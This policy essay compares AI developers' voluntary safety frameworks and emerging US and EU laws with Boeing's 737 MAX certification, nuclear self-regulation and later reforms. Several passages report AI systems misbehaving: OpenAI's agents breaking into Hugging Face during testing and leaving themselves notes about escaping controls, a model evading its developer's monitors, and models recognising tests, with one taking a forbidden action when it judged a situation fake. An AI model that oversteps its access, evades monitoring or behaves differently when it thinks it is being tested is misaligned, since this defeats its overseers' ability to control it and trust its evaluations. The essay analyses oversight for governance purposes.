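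AI developers also have a different history from Boeing's. Boeing had built its engineering culture over decades, and critics say it moved away from that culture under executives who came from elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic began with safety missions and very little experience of running dangerous systems. Many of the people who wrote those missions are still in charge, especially at Anthropic, which makes a takeover like the one Robison describes less likely. But Boeing's engineers knew that a critical system should not depend on one sensor, because aviation had learned that long before MCAS. AI developers have few such rules yet, so a company can fail without abandoning any established practice. In July 2026, even a board wholly devoted to OpenAI's founding mission would have needed someone to check that the monitoring software was switched on.

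## Voluntary AI frameworks have no certifying regulator

The Boeing employees who approved the MCAS safety documents used authority delegated by the FAA, which had to supervise them and could withdraw that authority. They applied rules that Boeing had not written. No US agency certifies frontier models, so none can delegate certification to an AI developer's staff. When staff at an American developer conclude that a model is safe enough to release, they act only for the company.

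The lack of a certifying regulator supports two opposite conclusions. On one view, the MAX is the wrong warning for AI. Airlines, passengers and foreign regulators trusted the aircraft because the FAA had certified it, without knowing how little the agency knew about MCAS. AI models carry no official approval that could mislead people like this. On the other view, the warning applies more strongly to AI, because two MAX aircraft crashed even though Boeing faced outside rules, government test pilots and an agency that could ground its aircraft.

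### Does it help that nobody has approved the model?

Official approval probably made people less careful about the MAX. Aviation authorities abroad largely accept the FAA's certification of American aircraft, under agreements that spare them from repeating the work. After the crashes, the European Union's regulator insisted on its own review before letting the MAX fly again, presumably because it thought it had relied too much on the FAA. This fits the Cato Institute's point about customers who rely on the government's checks.

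The absence of a regulator's approval may make buyers cautious, but that protects only people who can choose whether to use a model. A business that distrusts one model can buy another. Hugging Face had no such choice when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and neither would the victims of a biological weapon that a model had helped someone build. The worst harms in the frameworks would fall mostly on people who never chose the product, so buyers' caution is a weak safeguard against them.

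AI models also come with a document that resembles official approval. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards. A busy customer could mistake the card for an official test report, especially when it names government testers. California's legislators seem to have worried about a similar confusion. Their 2026 law on outside AI assessors, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to announce prominently that its criteria for assessors are not an endorsement of any AI system.

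A system card is still much weaker than a certificate. It is openly the developer's own account, and it may include unflattering results, such as Astra's ability to evade OpenAI's monitors. Few ordinary users read system cards. Business customers, journalists and officials are more likely to rely on them, though there is little evidence of how much they do.

Published documents can also help critics. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The group answered that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders could spot the problem because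 OpenAI had published both its rule and its test results. But no regulator had written the rule, so no one outside the company except a court had the authority to interpret it.

### Is a weak regulator better than none?

The argument that AI is in a worse position than Boeing assumes the FAA's checks reduced the risk. They almost certainly did after the second crash, when the agency grounded the MAX for 20 months and Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors. No American authority has a comparable power over frontier models. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) proposed letting the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, which current state law does not clearly allow.

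The benefit of FAA involvement before the crashes is harder to measure. A weak regulator can also do harm if it displaces other checks. In 2008, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration has approved through its strictest process. Patients gain from a good review, but if the review misses a fault, they may have lost both the protection they expected and the right to sue. A lenient AI regulator whose approval blocked lawsuits could leave the public worse off than it is now.

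Some of Boeing's problems also cannot occur at an AI developer. Unit members failed to tell the agency they represented what they knew, and an AI evaluator represents no agency. The conflict of interest does carry over, however, and an AI developer has fewer outsiders who might catch its mistakes. How serious that is depends on how much existing law makes up for the missing regulator.

### How voluntary the frameworks still are

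Legislators have started to make the frameworks compulsory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish them, despite the federal government's opposition to state regulation. As of December 2026, the main laws are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union's AI Act, which a voluntary Code of Practice supplements.

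| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| What must the developer publish? | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Its framework and details of its models | Summaries of its framework and model reports where needed; the full versions go to the EU's AI Office |
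| What must it follow? | Its own framework | Its own framework, and any state rules made under the Act | The Act's duties on testing, risk reduction and security; signatories also follow the Code |
| How soon must it report serious incidents? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
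| Who enforces it? | The attorney general | The Department of Financial Services and the attorney general | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
| What is the maximum fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Does anyone approve a model before release? | No | No | No, but the Commission can later require its withdrawal |

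#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with an equally powerful model but few sales only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and report critical incidents.

The statute requires a large developer's framework to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, outside assessments and the security of model weights, but it sets no minimum standard for those approaches. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it may be able to release a model under a weaker rule before anyone outside the company has seen the rule.

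The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.

The duty to report incidents under SB 53 is narrow. It mostly covers events that kill or injure people or cause the mass harm the statute calls catastrophic. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. The EU's Code, by contrast, gives signatories five days to report a serious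 cybersecurity breach involving a covered model.

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A vague or lenient threshold creates much less legal risk than a strict one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Publicity partly offsets the incentive to promise less, since critics and customers can compare frameworks and embarrass a company that weakens its own.

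The fines are small for companies of this size. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend the law as a way to gather evidence. They argue that writing rules too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed, so companies should design their own practices and then have their claims checked. But they also want California to get better at checking, so they partly agree with the objection.

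California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, will let the state designate expert assessors but does not require any developer to use one. Developers may pay assessors market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. A developer can still choose its assessor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the experiment. From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state AI law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

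Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which Latham & Watkins (2026) describe as a first among the states. A compliance audit can show whether a company kept its promises, but not whether they were strict enough.

#### New York

New York's law resembles California's in most respects. Davis Polk (2026) summarise it as requiring large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. It also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, as California's does (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

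The biggest difference is that New York has assigned the job to a regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the Department of Financial Services will have broad rulemaking and enforcement powers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to examining companies that know their business better than it does. It could use its rules to make vague frameworks more specific. It is less clear whether it could also impose its own safety thresholds, and it has little experience with AI models.

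#### The European Union

The AI Act imposes duties on developers regardless of what they have promised. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

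The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail. A company that signs the Code must write a framework, judge each model against it and send the AI Office a report before putting the model on the European market. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code also requires outside evaluation in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

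Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding, so Meta has to show some other way of meeting them. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could owe up to €600 million in fines. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw it.

Signatories still define the levels of risk they will accept, and the AI Office does not have to approve a model before release. The European system is therefore closer to American car regulation than to aviation regulation. It has a binding law and an authority that can intervene after release, but the law does not yet include a test as precise as the one for seat belts.

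### Investigations and lawsuits

The authorities that have responded most visibly to the Hugging Face break-in mainly enforce general laws. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena the same month. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI about the security and risks of its models, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a *Politico* article, adds that Bonta is also watching whether the wider industry complies with laws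 on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company advertises a safeguard that it does not use, the FTC can treat the claim as deception even if no law required the safeguard. A published framework can therefore have legal force without an AI statute, though this too gives companies a reason to promise little.

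A subpoena can uncover evidence that a developer would rather keep private, such as the emails in which OpenAI employees warned about monitoring. But this is not certification, because investigators usually start after something has gone wrong and must show that the company broke a law, whereas an applicant for a type certificate must show that its aircraft complies.

Private lawsuits can also set standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already matter in American negligence cases, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have done. Following common practice does not always meet that test. In 1932, a court held a tugboat owner liable for cargo lost at sea because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugs did not carry one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer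 that left monitoring software it already owned switched off could not excuse itself by showing that its rivals did the same.

Most prominent lawsuits so far concern harm to individual users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They also alleged that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests so that it could launch before Google. Such a case can force a company to hand over records of its release decisions, which critics otherwise rarely see.

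Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent against catastrophes. A company worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it as careful as the danger warrants. Victims would also have to prove that the company's model caused the harm, which may be difficult if a terrorist group used several models along with ordinary laboratory manuals.

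### The nuclear industry's institute

The best case for self-regulation comes from the American nuclear power industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The operators of other American reactors realised that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them, and by the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, thinks the leading AI companies are now in a similar position. He calls them "hostages of one another" because one company's recklessness can push the others to follow or damage all their reputations.

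Besides publishing good practice, INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, including experienced staff from other operators. The team watches work in the control room, examines maintenance and interviews employees, then reports to the company's chief executive and grades the plant. INPO also shares lessons from faults at one plant with the others. For many years it revealed the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so an executive with a poorly run plant had to face the others, whose businesses that plant endangered.

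The operators' mutual insurer, which covers damage to their plants, also considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal law gives the operators another shared interest. Each must insure itself against claims from the public, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute. The same law caps their total liability, though Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident could do.

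American reactors became much more reliable in the decades after 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules after the accident, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, also conclude that industry groups have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and recommend that AI groups such as the Frontier Model Forum learn from them.

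INPO has had failures too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. Neither INPO's reviews nor government inspections had caught the damage.

AI developers have no equivalent of INPO's inspections of nuclear plants. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share some information about threats and weaknesses, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's released models. That was a useful start, but neither company's staff examined how the other monitored its tests or handled warnings. Inspections by other companies' staff would be harder to arrange than in the nuclear industry. In 1979 American power companies mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer who saw another company's control room learned little that could win customers.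 An evaluator from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI might learn a great deal that would help Google compete. Independent inspectors could reduce this problem, though they would have less recent experience of building frontier models.

AI developers don't share insurance either. An insurer that had to pay for a catastrophe would have its own reason to demand inspections. But insurers have far less evidence for pricing the risk of an AI catastrophe than nuclear insurers had, who could study decades of reactor operation.

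Developers could create both of these themselves, but they cannot create a licensing regulator. American reactors need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can inspect them and order them to close. INPO spent years pressing the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, with little success. The plant shut in March 1987 only when the commission ordered it to, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. No regulator with comparable authority backs the commitments that AI developers made with the White House in September 2026. The European Commission comes closest, since it can require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but AI developers do not need its permission to begin.

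## Technical and practical differences between AI models and certified machines

Even with all the powers of the FAA, an AI regulator would have to examine a very different product from an aircraft. Some differences make the Boeing, Therac-25 and Deepwater Horizon failures less relevant to AI, and others make them more relevant. Several do not weaken the warning but raise doubts about whether the usual remedy, an independent certifier, would work.

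### What a certifier would check

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of safety rules across industries, reports that US aviation rules aim to keep critical system failures below one in a billion flight hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants the chance of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 per year of operation. No authority has set a comparable limit for AI. Behrens and Özcan find that developers instead watch for a loosely defined condition and may then take a loosely defined action.

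Setting a numerical risk limit is much easier than showing that a model meets it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit, under which a model would be too risky if it had at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that killed 1,000 people. To estimate an aircraft's failure rate, engineers measure how often its parts fail and calculate from that how often the whole system will, because testing a single aircraft for a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years. This method does not work for a language model, which has no separate parts with known failure rates.

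The lack of an agreed limit weakens the case for certification more than it weakens the warning from these accidents. Without one, a certifier would have to rely on its own discretion or borrow the developer's threshold, and a developer whose model it refused could fairly ask which requirement the model had failed. But a certifier can work without a single number. Britain's nuclear regulator mostly asks operators to show that reducing the risk further would cost disproportionately more than it was worth, and it judges each plant separately. A numerical limit also did little to protect passengers on the Boeing 737 MAX, because MCAS met its limit on paper partly because of a badly chosen assumption.

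The FAA also knows what an aircraft is for. The flight manual sets limits on weight and speed, and the certifier can usually assume that the pilot wants to land safely. A general-purpose model may help one user with homework and another with fraud, and some users will try hard to defeat its safeguards. Aviation has faced hostile use too, and the FAA required stronger cockpit doors after hijackers flew airliners into buildings in September 2001.

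Developers can narrow the range of uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. The public gets Fable, with safeguards that block many requests about hacking and biology, while vetted organisations get Mythos, with fewer restrictions. A certifier could approve each configuration separately. But approval of Fable would depend on its safeguards working, and Anthropic considers them extremely difficult, though not impossible, to get around. Open-ended use therefore strengthens the warning, because a developer has to make more assumptions about users than Boeing made about pilots, and any of them could be wrong.

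### Models that recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 conversations and coding sessions. When one random example of each was compared, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

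The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked. Evidence on whether they change their behaviour when they recognise one is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one from 2025, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that the behaviour is possible. A 2026 study found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do.

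Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In some cases, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and behaved well. In others, it seemed to treat the situation as fake and took a forbidden action.

Evaluators can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when the institute showed Opus 4.6 a test and a real conversation side by side, it identified the test 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. By contrast, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that early versions of Opus 4.6 often said they were being tested. According to Apollo's explanation,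 which Anthropic published in February 2026, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments and declined to give a formal assessment.

Critics of self-assessment want to involve outside bodies like Apollo, but Apollo's independence did not give it a valid test. A model's ability to recognize tests therefore adds to the warning against trusting a developer's own results, and extends it to any certifier that runs the same tests.

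Some machines behave differently when they are being tested, although individual parts such as sensors and valves do not. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model may learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, so the developer may be as unaware of it as the certifier. As with the cars, part of the remedy is to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use. To do that, an AI certifier would need the developer's usage records and probably access to the model's internals.

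### Replacement and recall

The FAA took just over five years to certify the MAX. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made Fable 5 public on 9 June 2026. The company published the system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and released the next version on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). At that pace, it would release about two dozen more models in the time it took to certify the MAX.

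Outside testers have to keep up with the pace of new releases. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, and the UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.6 for three. The pace also affects the developer's own evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence about alignment was somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, because its staff had used the newer model less.

A five-year review of every model would be useless, since the model would be obsolete long before it ended. A certifier could instead treat each new model as a variant of the last one and examine only the changes. Aviation already does this, and MCAS shows how a dangerous change can pass as a minor addition. The fast turnover of models is a good argument against copying aircraft certification, but it strengthens the warning about gradual drift, because the developer makes more release decisions with less time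 for each.

AI models that run on the developer's own computers are easier to recall than any aircraft. When users complained in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made it flatter them, OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Boeing needed 20 months to get the MAX back into American service. Easier recall is a reason to worry less about these models, because the developer can stop a fault from causing further harm.

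Someone still has to decide to act, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. A developer can't recall weights that it has published or that thieves have copied, and people who hold those weights can keep running the model and train away its safeguards. The warning is stronger for these models than it was for the MAX, which the FAA could ground even after airlines had bought it.

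### Harm before release and harm without wreckage

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, so a power to refuse release would not have prevented it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that for some kinds of misalignment, Anthropic's own use of its models is more likely to lead to a catastrophe than its customers' use. *Certified Safe* recommends regulating from early development onwards for related reasons, including the risk that models are stolen or used without authorisation inside the company developing them.

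An aircraft manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before it can fly a prototype, long before the FAA decides whether to approve the design. AI models can also cause harm during development, which strengthens the case for outside checks but means they should begin before testing, since starting a test may be the dangerous step.

After each MAX crash, investigators had wreckage, flight recorders and the name of the manufacturer. Much of the harm from AI will leave investigators less evidence. If a model helped fraudsters raise the number of successful scams in a city from 1,000 to 1,050 a month, no victim could tell whether theirs was one of the extra 50, and the developer might never hear about any of them. Barkett and colleagues think the difficulty of spotting AI failures strengthens their warning, because a fault can't be corrected until someone notices it.

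They are probably right about harms like fraud. Boeing paid heavily for its crashes, and the prospect of paying gives a company some reason to be careful. But conventional machines can also do harm that people are slow to recognise. Hospitals with a Therac-25 saw only their own injured patients, and the maker told one hospital that it knew of no other overdoses, even though it had already heard of some.

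### Rating a model's hacking ability as Boeing rated MCAS

Boeing's hazard assessment for MCAS had four steps: describe a possible failure, rate its severity, look up the highest probability allowed for that rating, and show that the design stayed within that limit. A certifier could try the same steps for a model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

The failure might be that a user gets the model to help with a seriously damaging attack. Aviation's severity ratings carry over fairly well. A brief outage at a shop's website could count as minor, the loss of a hospital's computers as hazardous, and a long regional power cut as catastrophic.

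Developers currently rate the model's capability instead of the damage. In the lower of Anthropic's two tiers, a model gives meaningful help with known techniques but still needs people for large operations. In the upper tier, Tier 2, it can run whole operations alone and develop new methods. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but described it as "getting closer to Tier 2". The model produced complete exploits in 222 of 410 attempts on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

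Anthropic published that rating on the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). The two companies use different scales, so the ratings alone do not show which model is more dangerous. A regulator could make the ratings comparable by imposing a common scale.

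Choosing the allowed probability is harder but possible, and the unit matters a great deal. Aviation limits hazardous failures to one in ten million per flight hour. If the same limit applied to each AI conversation, and people had a billion conversations a day, it would allow 100 hazardous failures daily. A limit per year, like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, avoids this problem.

The equivalence fails at the last step, showing that the model meets the limit. A calculation like Boeing's for MCAS would be:

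expected attacks per year = attempts per year × P(safeguards fail) × P(attack succeeds)

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it, but the remaining 8.5% isn't a reliable middle term for the formula because it applies only to the tricks OpenAI tried. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, they can repeat or publish it, and the safeguards will then fail nearly every time until OpenAI fixes them. Unlike a faulty sensor, attackers also look for the moment when a failure will do the most damage, so the number of attempts and the failure rate both change too quickly to use in the formula.

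Aviation offers a partial precedent for certifying AI models, because it does not normally assign failure probabilities to software errors either. Instead, the severity of a potential failure determines how rigorously the manufacturer must specify, test and independently check the code. Anthropic's tiers already work somewhat like this, since they inform which safeguards the company needs before a broad release. A certifier could likewise require deeper outside testing for more dangerous abilities.

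It would also have to repeat the rating whenever those abilities grew, which Boeing failed to do when it gave MCAS more power. A model can become more capable without any retraining. In the Chrome test, Mythos 5.1 scored an average of 11.8 out of 16 when left alone, and 12.6 when the software running the test prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early.

### An excuse every new industry makes?

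Critics may reply that every new industry thinks the old rules don't fit it. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25, made a similar argument about software. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published an investigation of the accidents in 1993, found that AECL's safety analysis had left out programming errors. AECL reasoned that it had tested the program extensively and that software, unlike hardware, does not wear out.

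AECL was right that software doesn't wear out, but it mistakenly dropped one kind of check without adding another. It assigned tiny probabilities to the computer selecting the wrong energy or mode, without justifying them. It also removed hardware safety devices that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had used to guard against dangerous settings. The Therac-20 had a similar software fault, but those devices had kept it from overdosing patients.

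By this standard, speed is the weakest of the AI industry's arguments, because developers choose their own release dates and decide how many days to give outside testers. The lack of an agreed risk limit is a better argument, but it is weaker than it seems, because Britain's nuclear regulator works without relying mainly on such a limit.

The best-supported difference is that AI models can recognize when they are being tested. AECL, the Therac-25's manufacturer, supplied a number it could not justify, whereas Apollo declined to give a finding on Opus 4.6 and Anthropic published the reason. But Anthropic released the model without the further experiments that Apollo thought necessary. Anthropic relied on its own tests and those of the UK AI Security Institute, which warned that test recognition complicated its results too.

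## Reforms after the failures and whether oversight became independent

Governments responded to these failures with new laws, new agencies or both. Whether the new overseers were independent of the companies they checked depends on three things. An independent overseer must have the legal power to withhold approval or stop a product's use, and be willing to use it. It must have enough expert staff, and learn enough of what the company knows, to make its own judgments. And people must be able to report problems without the company punishing them through their pay, promotion or jobs.

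An overseer can have any one of these without the others. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX but lacked the information to judge it, so a reform that only gave it another power to refuse would have changed little.

### The aviation law of 2020

Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) 21 months after the second MAX crash. Much of the act concerns what manufacturers must tell the FAA, and three of its disclosure requirements would have covered MCAS. The maker of a large airliner must now disclose the design details and failure modes of any system that moves the controls without a pilot's command, every failure it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any handling fault that it needs software to correct.

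Other provisions deal with how Boeing presented MCAS. A company that wants to modify an approved aircraft must list all new systems and planned changes in a single document at the start. The FAA must check at several points during certification whether later changes have made a system novel. Flight manuals must describe any system that acts without the pilot's command.

The Act also limits some of the commercial pressure. As codified in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, it bars manufacturers from offering buyers a rebate tied to pilot training before the FAA has decided what training pilots need. Boeing's promise to Southwest of $1 million off each aircraft would have broken that rule.

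The FAA may delegate a finding on a feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic only after it has validated the assumptions about how people will behave. This restriction does not cover routine tasks. For MCAS, the FAA would have had to examine the assumption that pilots respond within four seconds. But that figure came from the FAA's own guidance, so its engineers would have had to question that guidance. A separate provision addresses this weakness by requiring realistic response times based on test data or similar evidence, but it takes effect only once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations.

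The Act requires the FAA to approve each new unit member, a Boeing employee who signs for the agency, and lets it withdraw approval at any time, for any reason. Managers who interfere with unit members' work face fines. But unit members report interference to an office of the manufacturer, which investigates and then sends the FAA its results, so the company sees complaints about its own managers before the FAA does. The Act also created confidential reporting channels at the FAA and whistleblower protections for manufacturers' employees, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*.

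#### Late rules and an exemption

Congress wanted aircraft manufacturers to run safety-management systems like those that offshore regulators had come to require. It told the FAA to start writing the rule within 30 days and finish it within two years after that, by early 2023, but the FAA didn't publish the rule until April 2024. Manufacturers were supposed to have their systems in place by the end of 2024, but the rule gives existing manufacturers until May 2027. The FAA was also supposed to convene a panel of experts on Boeing's delegated staff within 30 days, but the panel first met in March 2023, more than two years late.

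Congress itself loosened one requirement. The Act barred the FAA from certifying large airliners after 27 December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. Boeing still needed certificates for the last two versions of the MAX, and argued that pilots would be safer if all versions had similar cockpits. In December 2022 Congress exempted aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the Act. In return, it required safety enhancements to every MAX, including those already flying, within three years of the MAX 10's certification. The original rule did not cover aircraft already flying, so the change may have made passengers safer in some ways and less safe in others.

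### What reviewers found at Boeing

The panel had 24 members, including people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other companies with delegated powers. At least 18 had to support a recommendation for it to enter the report, so the report's criticisms had broad support among the members. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. They published their findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

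The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit members, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But retaliation remained possible, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. Managers who set an employee's pay could also end up investigating that employee's safety report. Many staff doubted that Boeing's reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager about concerns. The panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those concerns.

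The panel also looked at executive bonuses at Boeing, where product safety made up about 4% of the annual award for 2022. In August 2023 the company changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation", although the 2020 Act called for a code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority. The new wording is weak evidence about Boeing's conduct. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

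The DOT inspector general's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA audited Boeing often but did not keep a full record of what it had checked. The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its policy required 54. Inspectors chose what to audit largely from their own experience and whatever was happening on the factory floor. They seldom worked outside the weekday first shift, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times. The FAA's audit database recorded a manufacturing process only if the inspector found something wrong with it, so nobody could tell which of the more than 6,800 final-assembly processes for the 737 and 787 had been examined.

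The auditors also followed up 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had passed to the FAA. The agency had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average. Boeing was now telling the FAA about complaints within a week instead of almost six months, but it still left out details the agency needed to judge Boeing's investigations, and the FAA did not require Boeing to supply them. A law against interference is less useful to a unit member deciding whether to complain if the answer takes more than a year.

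### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the blowout to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. In September 2023 workers removed the four bolts that held the plug in place so they could open it and repair rivets. Someone closed it the next day without putting the bolts back. Boeing's procedures called for a record of the removal, which would have triggered an inspection, but nobody created the record. The plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch over later flights until it came free.

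The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) attributes the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and lists the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing cause. For at least ten years, workers had struggled to follow the procedure for removing parts. The FAA had accepted Boeing's earlier attempts to fix the procedure, and the FAA's records systems could not reveal that the problem kept recurring. Boeing had a voluntary safety-management system by the time of the accident, but the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) says it lacked formal FAA oversight and did not identify the risks in advance.

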